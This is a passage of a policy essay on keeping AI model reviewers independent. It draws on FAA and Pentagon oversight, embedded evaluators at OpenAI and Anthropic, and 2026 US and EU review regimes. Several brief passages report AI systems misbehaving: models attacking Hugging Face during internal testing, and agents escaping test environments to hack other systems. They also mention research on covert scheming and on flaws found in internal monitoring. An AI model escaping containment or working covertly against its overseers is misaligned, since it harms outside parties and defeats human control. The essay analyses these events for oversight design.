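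Boeing also had worrying evidence that never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. In its 2020 final report, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

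The FAA had relied on delegation for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any government inspector could. But the FAA depended on people paid by Boeing to tell it which changes mattered. Its engineers could not ask about a change they had not heard of, even though the agency had the legal authority to ask for almost anything.

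An AI reviewer could be in the same position if a developer changed a model's tools or permissions after submitting its safety case. A duty to report changes, like the one at Milestone B, would help more than the right to read every document.

### Former officials at defense contractors

An official who expects to work for a contractor has a reason not to antagonize it. GAO reported in 2021 that 14 large defense contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials in 2019. *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021) breaks that total down into 1,616 acquisition officials and 102 former generals, admirals or senior civilians.

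Only about 1.7 percent of the 100,660 such officials who left the Defense Department from 2014 through 2019 were working for these contractors, compared with 2.5 percent of all other former military and civilian staff. Restrictions on later employment may have discouraged some officials from taking these jobs, and many may have retired or joined consultancies or smaller contractors.

More direct conflicts of interest seem to be rarer. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) used 2006 data to examine former officials at 52 contractors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2,435 of them were subject to employment restrictions. At least 422 could have worked on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine could have worked on the same contracts they once oversaw. GAO stressed that this did not imply any violations.

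These counts can't show how much the prospect of a job affected decisions. They may leave out officials who went easy on a contractor but never got an offer, and include strict officials who were hired for their expertise. A better test would compare the decisions of officials who later joined a contractor with those of colleagues who reviewed similar programs but didn't join one.

In AI, the pool of specialists is small, and people move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Gizmodo reports that Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, left OpenAI for the evaluator METR after complaining that OpenAI's economic research team had become an advocacy arm. A former employee like him may be a tougher reviewer than someone who has never worked at the company. The greater risk is probably an evaluator who hopes to get a job at an AI company, since these companies can usually pay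 much more than nonprofits.

### Belief in the mission

People who spend years on a program tend to believe in it, because those who don't are likely to leave. They may therefore think failure less likely, and delay more harmful, than an outsider would. At an AI company, a safety researcher may think that holding back a model would only help a less careful rival. This could be true, so outsiders can't tell from the belief alone whether the researcher has come to side with the company.

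Independent cost estimates show how much a reviewer without this attachment can help. The Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation makes its own cost estimates for the largest weapons programs. In 2015 the Air Force expected the missile now called Sentinel to cost $62 billion. The independent office's 2016 estimate ranged from $85 billion to more than $100 billion, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved the program's first milestone using $85 billion. By 2024 the estimate was $141 billion. The figures treat inflation differently, so the comparison is rough, but the independent office's estimate was clearly closer than the Air Force's, though still too low.

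GAO found a similar pattern in a 2008 review of weapons funding. Independent cost estimates were generally more accurate than the military services' own, but often still too low. Part of the reason may be that independent estimators start from the program's description of what it will build. Even an estimator with no stake in the program will leave out the cost of new missile silos if they accept that the Air Force can reuse its old ones.

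Sentinel's first approval also shows that independence is of limited use when the reviewer only advises. The estimators gave the acquisition chief a range, and the chief chose the lowest number.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

According to MeriTalk, Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to advise the defense secretary on weapons tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, which had 94 military and civilian staff. Military Times (2025) reported that 46 would remain. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to DefenseScoop. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a news report that the testing office's budget would fall by 80 percent.

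In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he estimated the savings at $300 million a year. The department's spokesman said the reorganization placed more trust in military commands.

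Critics replied that the office saves money by finding faults before the Pentagon spends billions on a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called weakening the office "dangerous" and warned that it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk. If the lost oversight raised that spending by 0.4 percent, the increase would cancel out a year of savings from the cuts.

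GAO's 2015 finding that the office caused few significant disputes and limited delay strengthens the critics' case. The finding doesn't prove the office needed 94 people, and the cuts alone don't show that Hegseth wanted weaker tests. An efficient reorganisation and an attempt to silence a reviewer could look the same at first. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the smaller office examines fewer weapons, or finds fewer problems in those it examines.

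Congress had protected the office's existence and duties but not its staff. Hegseth also put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office during the transition. Quade had relevant experience but came from one of the services whose weapons the office assesses. Other reviewers in the department could reasonably conclude that a legal duty to test weapons would not protect their budgets.

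### Safety staff who own shares

AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares. A safety researcher who owns shares loses money if the company delays a successful product or if a disaster damages the company. Suppose blocking a good model would lower the share price by 3 percent and releasing a seriously flawed one would lower it by 30 percent. A researcher who cared only about the shares would block the model when the chance of a serious flaw exceeded 3 / (30 + 3), or about 9 percent.

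That is much stricter than 50 percent, so shares can make a reviewer more careful than fear of blame alone would. But it is much looser than society's 1 percent in the earlier example, because the share price reflects only the harm that the company pays for. The number of shares doesn't change the 9 percent figure, since it multiplies both losses equally, but it does change how strongly the financial motive competes with the researcher's conscience.

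Shares can also discourage criticism if the company can take them away. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes how OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements to prevent hundreds of former employees from criticising it. Departing staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, until OpenAI dropped the terms in 2024 after press coverage. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 did criticise it publicly.

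OpenAI's main check on its own staff is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), this committee has an effective right to stop releases. It may use that right less readily because the foundation's directors appoint it. *OpenAI Report Card*, another campaign page, reports that nine of those 11 directors also sit on the company's board, where they have obligations to investors. Committee members could still refuse a release, but they would be opposing a company that most of their fellow directors help run.

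### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators don't usually own shares in the developer, but they need its permission to see anything important. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) explained that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered all of them payment, which never depended on the results. But even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited to test the next model.

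In September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups that November. An embedded assessor works inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access to some of its internal systems, documents and staff.

| Assessor | Main subject | Selected terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
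| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment |

The groups have different relationships with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do valuable research, but a company that could sell itself to OpenAI has more to lose from angering it than a nonprofit does. Its findings are better treated as help with debugging than as an independent verdict.

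OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This could keep out someone who owns a competitor's shares, but it also lets the company choose among its reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a cooling-off period to protect trade secrets. That would mean stopping evaluators from going straight to work for a rival, whereas a rule to prevent capture would have to stop them from going straight to work for OpenAI.

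In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it first raises disagreements with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. This process is better than relying on one manager's goodwill, but the last appeal is still to people within OpenAI's structure. Charnock and colleagues recommend eventually taking serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

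The publication rules are looser than in 2025, though still restrictive. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if redactions or refused access affected its conclusions, and the committee gets the full version. However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public could learn least about the models that no outside customer has tested.

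Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also means that an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that information is missing.

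Employees may find it hard to give such a warning. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before the two can have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

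By early December the access itself was in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo's public complaint is a good sign of its independence, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already called the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. But if Meinke is right, Apollo may still lack the evidence to answer the questions it came to answer.

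METR had a related problem at Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgement of it.

### What reviewers learn from being close

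Keeping reviewers at a distance often makes them depend even more on the developer, because the developer chooses what to send them. Embedded reviewers can inspect the systems directly and notice things that nobody thought to mention.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Testing a model through its public interface would not have revealed them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded work, but the timing of the breach supports the argument.

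Independence is worth little if a reviewer can't find the flaws, so closeness to a program can be worth some loss of independence. In an invented example, a distant reviewer finds 40 of 100 serious flaws and reports them all. An embedded reviewer finds 80 but plays down a quarter of them out of loyalty or fear, so 60 lead to action. The embedded reviewer is more useful, and would remain so until capture suppressed half of the findings. This comparison leaves out the false confidence that a captured reviewer might give the public.

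A short visit brings less of this benefit. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If an assessor needs a month to learn how a company works, a six-week pilot leaves about two weeks of fully informed work.

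### Testing the remedies

Separate funding is meant to stop a program from punishing its reviewer. The Pentagon testing office's money didn't come from the weapons programs it judged, but the Secretary of Defense, whose department wanted the weapons, could still cut its staff. GAO is better protected from the Pentagon because it works for Congress. For AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers as assessors, partly because they don't depend on developers' money. The centers would also provide a second opinion in the federal process, in which the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges models against it. But they depend on government sponsors, who may be eager to use the models.

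Guaranteed access helps more than money when a reviewer mainly fears not being invited back. The guarantee has to include a consequence for breaking it, such as withholding approval until the developer provides what the reviewer asked for. Otherwise a developer can agree to broad access and narrow it later, as Apollo says OpenAI did. The FAA's experience also suggests requiring developers to report important changes without being asked. Neither rule would keep a reviewer who sees the evidence from favoring a company they want to work for.

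Rotation is meant to limit the friendships and shared beliefs that develop between assessors and the people they review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, normally for no more than seven years at one site. AI companies change faster, so a shorter limit might make sense, but replacing the whole team every six weeks would lose most of what it had learned. Staggered terms would keep some experienced people on each team. Rotation could make the career problem worse if assessors left for the companies they had just reviewed, so it needs a cooling-off period before they can take those jobs.

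Published dissent changes who takes the blame. In the earlier example, investigators traced one missed flaw in 50 to the reviewer, which led to a 50 percent limit. Suppose signed dissents let investigators trace half of missed flaws to the person who overruled the dissent, and that person faced the same consequences as the reviewer. A missed flaw would then be, on average, 25 times as bad for that person as a delay. Their limit would fall to 1 in 26, or about 4 percent, which is a large improvement but still looser than society's 1 percent. Publishing dissent works only if dissenters keep their jobs and the company can't redact the substance of what they wrote.

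A second reviewer helps most when the first has come to share the program's beliefs, provided the second has a different employer and different evidence. On Sentinel, the independent cost office made the first official estimate less wrong, but a third office using the same description of the silos might have missed the same costs. For an AI model, the second reviewer should therefore run some new tests before reading the developer's safety case. If the two reviewers disagree and the decision-maker chooses the more convenient answer, they should have to explain why in writing.

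## Government review of AI models before release in 2026

A government agency is an obvious choice for a second reviewer because its staff do not work for the developer or receive the developer's shares as pay. The US government reviewed some frontier models in 2026 through a process it calls voluntary. It has not published the standard it applies. In June, it showed that it could take a model off the market.

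### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking ability. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

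The first task was to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" that receive it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

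The 30 days come before release to those partners. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month. It also does not specify what officials may decide when the 30 days end. Under its last clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The government already had agreements to test some models. Early agreements gave federal testers access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added a threshold and a staged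 release. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review could still miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On June 12, before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, a related model for the general public. Officials feared that users could get around the models' guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). The controls barred Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

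On June 26 the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Alignment with US interests is a much broader test than whether users can get around the guardrails, and Lutnick's statement doesn't make clear which test Fable had passed.

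OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on the same day that Mythos 5 got partial clearance. The company said the government had requested the limit and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

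Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the preview. OpenAI described sharing information about its partners, but the Chinese news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) says officials had to approve access case by case. If so, the government was choosing OpenAI's first customers, which gave it much more control than being told who they were.

*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) argues that the treatment of GPT-5.6 showed the government was starting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have tested its model against the government's framework beforehand, because the framework did not exist yet. Semafor reported that people familiar with the plans expected the finished framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. Companies therefore had to pass the review before they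 could learn what it required, although early cases can be a sensible basis for new rules.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished by its August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials went through it with more than ten companies on August 4, and that three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). There seem to be no reports of a release since then.

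Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. These precautions make sense because a government store of unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies.

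Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Reviewers would then see roughly what the public would get, but the review would come too late to prevent any harm from training or from use by the company's own staff.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd from a safety point of view, because a developer cannot correct a mistake in an open model after releasing it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and help defenders, according to 高. The exclusion does less damage while the most capable models are closed. But if a developer trained an open model with Mythos-like abilities, the framework would not cover it.

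On September 29 the White House added a one-page accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It asks companies for several levels of checks on their models, with roles for outside assessors and an independent part of the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump described it as "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. The accord does little to clarify the government's own reviews.

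### Which parts of a gate exist

A weapons program manager can look up who decides at Milestone B and what that person must consider, but the equivalent rules are much less clear for an AI developer.

| Part of the gate | What the order makes public | What is secret or known only from news reports | What has no public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A preference for nearly finished models | Review before training or staff use |
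| Threshold | It depends on cyber ability | The level itself, and what counts as a national security risk | Thresholds for biological weapons or loss of control |
| Evidence | A benchmark and government access to the model | The benchmark's tasks and results | Proof that the safeguards work |
| Reviewer | The NSA director determines what is covered | Various officials share the review | One person who decides on release |
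| Decisions | None about release | Limited preview and later clearance, in GPT-5.6's case | The options and the grounds for choosing each |
| Consequence | None | None reported | What happens after a refusal, and how to appeal |

The gap in evidence matters because the benchmark measures how dangerous a model could be, but the June dispute was about a model's protections. Developers can't tell from the order how officials will weigh the two.

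Nobody has a job equivalent to a milestone decision authority's, either. In August the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, and the White House had not put any one department or official in charge, according to 高. A developer might have to satisfy all three without knowing whose objection would be decisive. If the three officials let a dangerous model through, each could blame the others.

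The order alone does not create a gate, because it does not require developers to stop work or officials to decide whether a model may be released. In June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose the consequence that the order lacked. Those powers are a crude tool for this purpose, since a rule about foreign nationals also cut off American users.

### Whether this is licensing

The administration argues that the process is voluntary because the order lets developers choose whether to submit a model, and section 3 gives nobody the power to block a release. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a request, and the export controls on Anthropic are a separate matter. A Commerce Department spokesman described the talks with Anthropic as a way to keep the country ahead in AI while protecting its security.

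Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues the opposite in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer would take a big risk by turning down a request.

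Conner calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. Legally the two can coexist, because the order provides only that section 3 does not authorise licensing, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. But the limit on section 3 gives developers little protection if the Commerce Department can require a licence under a different law, as it did ten days after Trump signed the order.

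Conner's further claim, that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, is harder to establish. The stated reason for the controls was weak guardrails, and Conner accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. But the Defense Department was also fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. Conner also imagines an administration naming one political party as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other. No public rule prohibits this, although there is no sign that anyone has done it.

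The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has criticised the arrangement as power without a standard. This objection seems stronger than the dispute over the word "licensing", because even supporters of strict government review could agree with it. A company that loses an ordinary licence can compare the official reasons with the published rule and ask a court to intervene. The executive order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, and The Next Web describes the review as a gate that they "cannot publicly evaluate or challenge". Five Democratic senators have asked the White House what standards it uses and why it restricted Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance" system because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

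The companies disagree mostly about what form the rules should take. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, while OpenAI wants one national standard that replaces state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A smaller first step could follow the practice for weapons programs. Congress gets a written record of every Milestone B decision within 15 days, and officials could send it a similar record for each AI model, classified if necessary.

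### The NSA as rule-maker and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous about who makes the second decision. Its sentence about the director's determination could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both, and another clause assigns the decision about individual models to "the Federal Government" without specifying an official. But the order doesn't name anyone else to make that decision, so the federation's reading is reasonable.

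Weapons programs also give both jobs to one official, the milestone decision authority, who sets the criteria for leaving a phase and later judges the program against them. But the program can read those criteria in advance, and GAO can later check whether the official applied them. If the NSA raised its threshold after seeing a model it wanted released quickly, the public would have no way of knowing.

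The government also wants to use these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. Since the agencies get early access to any covered model that a developer submits, they have some reason to want a low threshold for coverage. The order calls for limits on how officials use the models, but the details would be in the unpublished framework.

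Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense. If the tasks were published, developers could train their models on them, which would make the results meaningless, and attackers could learn from them. But the NSA could still publish how many models it had examined, how many it had designated and how long the reviews took, much as the Pentagon's testing office reported that the MALD-J had navigation errors while keeping the causes classified.

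The criteria for trusted partners would be even easier to publish, because they contain no information about how to attack a computer. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network could then work out whether it qualified without contacts at the White House. The federation also proposes that federally funded research centers act as assessors. It admits that this would take time and money, but points out that the centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

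*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by proposing a public scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and the scale would be modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would also work inside AI companies, much as Pentagon inspectors work inside weapons factories. The difficult part would be defining the levels precisely enough for two examiners to agree on which one applies, which AI companies have struggled to do for their own thresholds.

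Secrecy also favours the companies that officials invited to the briefings. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer can ask whether its model is covered, but it may have to decide whether to join without knowing what that involves.

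### The fear of losing ground to China

Until the spring of 2026, the White House preferred rapid innovation without guardrails as a way to beat China, according to Axios. People who still hold that view object to almost any review because a delay gives Chinese developers, who don't have to wait for the NSA, time to catch up.

A delay matters more if it also holds up the next model. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and every model waits 30 days. If engineers keep working on the next model during the wait, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If each review also stopped that work, the lead would shrink with each review and eventually disappear. The order covers only the period before release, so it is closer to the first case.

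The objection is stronger against the June export controls. A foreign business that lost its AI model overnight has a good reason to keep a Chinese one as a backup, even though the controls lasted only 18 days. Predictable rules would reduce the worry about losing access again, which is a reason to publish the framework. A review can also protect the US lead if it stops a rival from using an American model to break into American networks.

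### The European Union's powers

The European Union has clearer powers but does not require developers to wait for approval at any fixed point. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

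The EU's AI Act also has a public threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. Developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross this threshold, but nobody outside the government can do so for the NSA's. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, though, because a large model may be harmless while a smaller one may be good at hacking.

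The Commission may soon test these powers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could take a model off the European market but do little about what the model did before release, even if it attacked someone outside the company.

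### Approving AI models like drugs

Before 2026, much of the debate over licensing was about whether AI needed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Supporters like drug approval because companies must produce evidence before they can sell anything, and the regulator can refuse. Drug approval also gives companies a reason to run better tests, which a danger threshold does not.

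In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, define approval regulation as a combination of minimum required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The 2026 arrangement doesn't meet this definition, because the order neither requires developers to run experiments nor ties a licence to the results. The arrangement has some of the drawbacks of licensing, such as delay and official discretion, but lacks the rule that makes drug companies produce evidence.

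Even the 30-day period works differently for drugs. A company can generally begin human trials of a new drug in the United States 30 days after filing an application, unless the FDA has put the trial on hold. No public rule establishes whether an AI developer may release a model if the government does not respond, or how officials can stop the release.

Carpenter and Ezell thought that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, for four main reasons. The events of 2026 support some of these better than others. One reason was that the product is hard to define. This has held up well, since the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and the framework reportedly still lacks clear terms. A developer can also retrain a model or give it new tools after approval, while a drug stays chemically the same.

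They also worried about deep uncertainty, meaning that regulators may not know which harms to test for. With OpenAI's long-running model, for example, a regulator that had required the company's existing tests would probably have missed the failures too.

Their point that the risks could spread also applies before release. A drug in a trial mainly endangers the volunteers who take it, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. An AI regulator that copied only the FDA's final approval of drugs would have acted too late to prevent the attack, but one that also copied its control over trials might have asked about the test environment beforehand.

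The fourth difficulty was that many organisations build, adapt and deploy AI, so a regulator may not know whom to hold responsible. The June cases are weaker evidence for this difficulty, because Anthropic and OpenAI controlled access to their own models and the government could restrict that access by dealing with one company at a time. The problem would be much harder with open models, which the framework leaves out.

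Carpenter and Ezell also hoped that governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests before deciding on an approval system. The 12-day preview of GPT-5.6 was a chance to do that. Officials could have published what they wanted to find out, what the partners reported and why they then agreed to a wider release. Without such a record, other regulators can learn little from the preview except that it delayed the launch.

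## One model taken through fixed gates and through repeated review

Drug approval and the Pentagon's milestones both rely on a few large decisions at fixed points. GAO spent decades advising the Pentagon on how to make such decisions, but since 2022 it has urged the department to develop weapons in short, repeated cycles. AI developers face a similar choice between reviewing a model at a few fixed gates and reviewing it continuously.

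### What GAO now recommends

GAO's *Leading Practices* (2023) describes how 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX and Volvo Group, develop products that combine hardware and software. In the older approach, a company fixes every requirement at the start, works through milestones in order and delivers one finished product. The 14 companies instead start with a general need and repeat three overlapping cycles, in which they simulate designs, test a complete prototype with users in realistic conditions, and prepare to manufacture and deliver it. If the prototype doesn't meet users' needs, the team goes back to simulation. The goal is a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers would find worth having. The company improves it later through software updates and new models.

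Funding follows the same pattern. GAO's *Leading Practices* (2025) found that the eight companies it studied reconsider the case for each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design. Volvo Group used to commit a project's full budget early, at fixed gates. According to GAO, this made ending a project "painful" and slow, even when nobody needed the product any more. Volvo now releases money as the design progresses, and senior leaders meet the team after integrated tests to decide whether to continue. That meeting is still a gate, but Volvo has committed less money by then. GAO also mentions a hybrid method with repeated cycles between five fixed gates, so a company can adopt the cycles without giving up gates.

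GAO has kept two pieces of its older advice. The companies start developing a product only when they are confident its technologies are mature enough, and in 2026 GAO still gave level 7 as an example of maturity. They also remove parts that aren't ready, which the industry calls off-ramping. The Jaguar team removed its night vision system this way in the 1990s. Volvo builds its vehicles around a common architecture so that it can move a delayed technology to a later truck.

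The advice has changed mainly in its purpose. GAO's slide set *Leading Practices* (2024) contrasts the two approaches. The priority has moved from capability and cost to schedule, and the main theme from "knowledge attainment" to "speed to market". AI developers are already fast, so they need this advice less than the Pentagon does.

The evidence for the newer approach is also thinner than the evidence for mature technology. GAO chose the 14 companies partly for their financial success and relied heavily on interviews, so GAO can't show how many failed companies worked in the same way. Danfoss, which makes industrial equipment, told GAO that its products took under 20 months on average to reach customers in 2021, down from over 35 months four years earlier. Other changes at Danfoss could have contributed to that improvement.

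Few weapons programs have tried the whole approach, so they provide little further evidence. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024) found that the military departments had fully adopted the approach only in their policies for software programs, and that some officials thought it did not apply to their program or was not feasible. In 2026, only 16 of 48 programs had or planned a minimum viable product that met GAO's criteria.

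Repeating a cycle doesn't help much if the buyer commits too early each time. The Army has gone through three versions of an augmented-reality headset since 2018. It produced nearly 10,000 headsets across the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, according to GAO.

For AI, the most useful part of the advice is to reopen a decision when new evidence arrives. Off-ramping also applies well to AI. For example, a developer could release a model without web access if the safeguards for browsing were not ready. Releasing a minimal product and learning from its users is riskier, because it may harm people outside the company. A developer also shouldn't treat safeguards as features to add later.

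### Four fixed gates

Heron is an invented frontier model, and its deadlines, test results and failure rates are illustrative. Its developer plans a large training run, then eight weeks of use by 100 employees, a month of use by selected partners, and general release through the developer's own service.

| Gate | Question | Minimum evidence | Who decides | Time limit | Result of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
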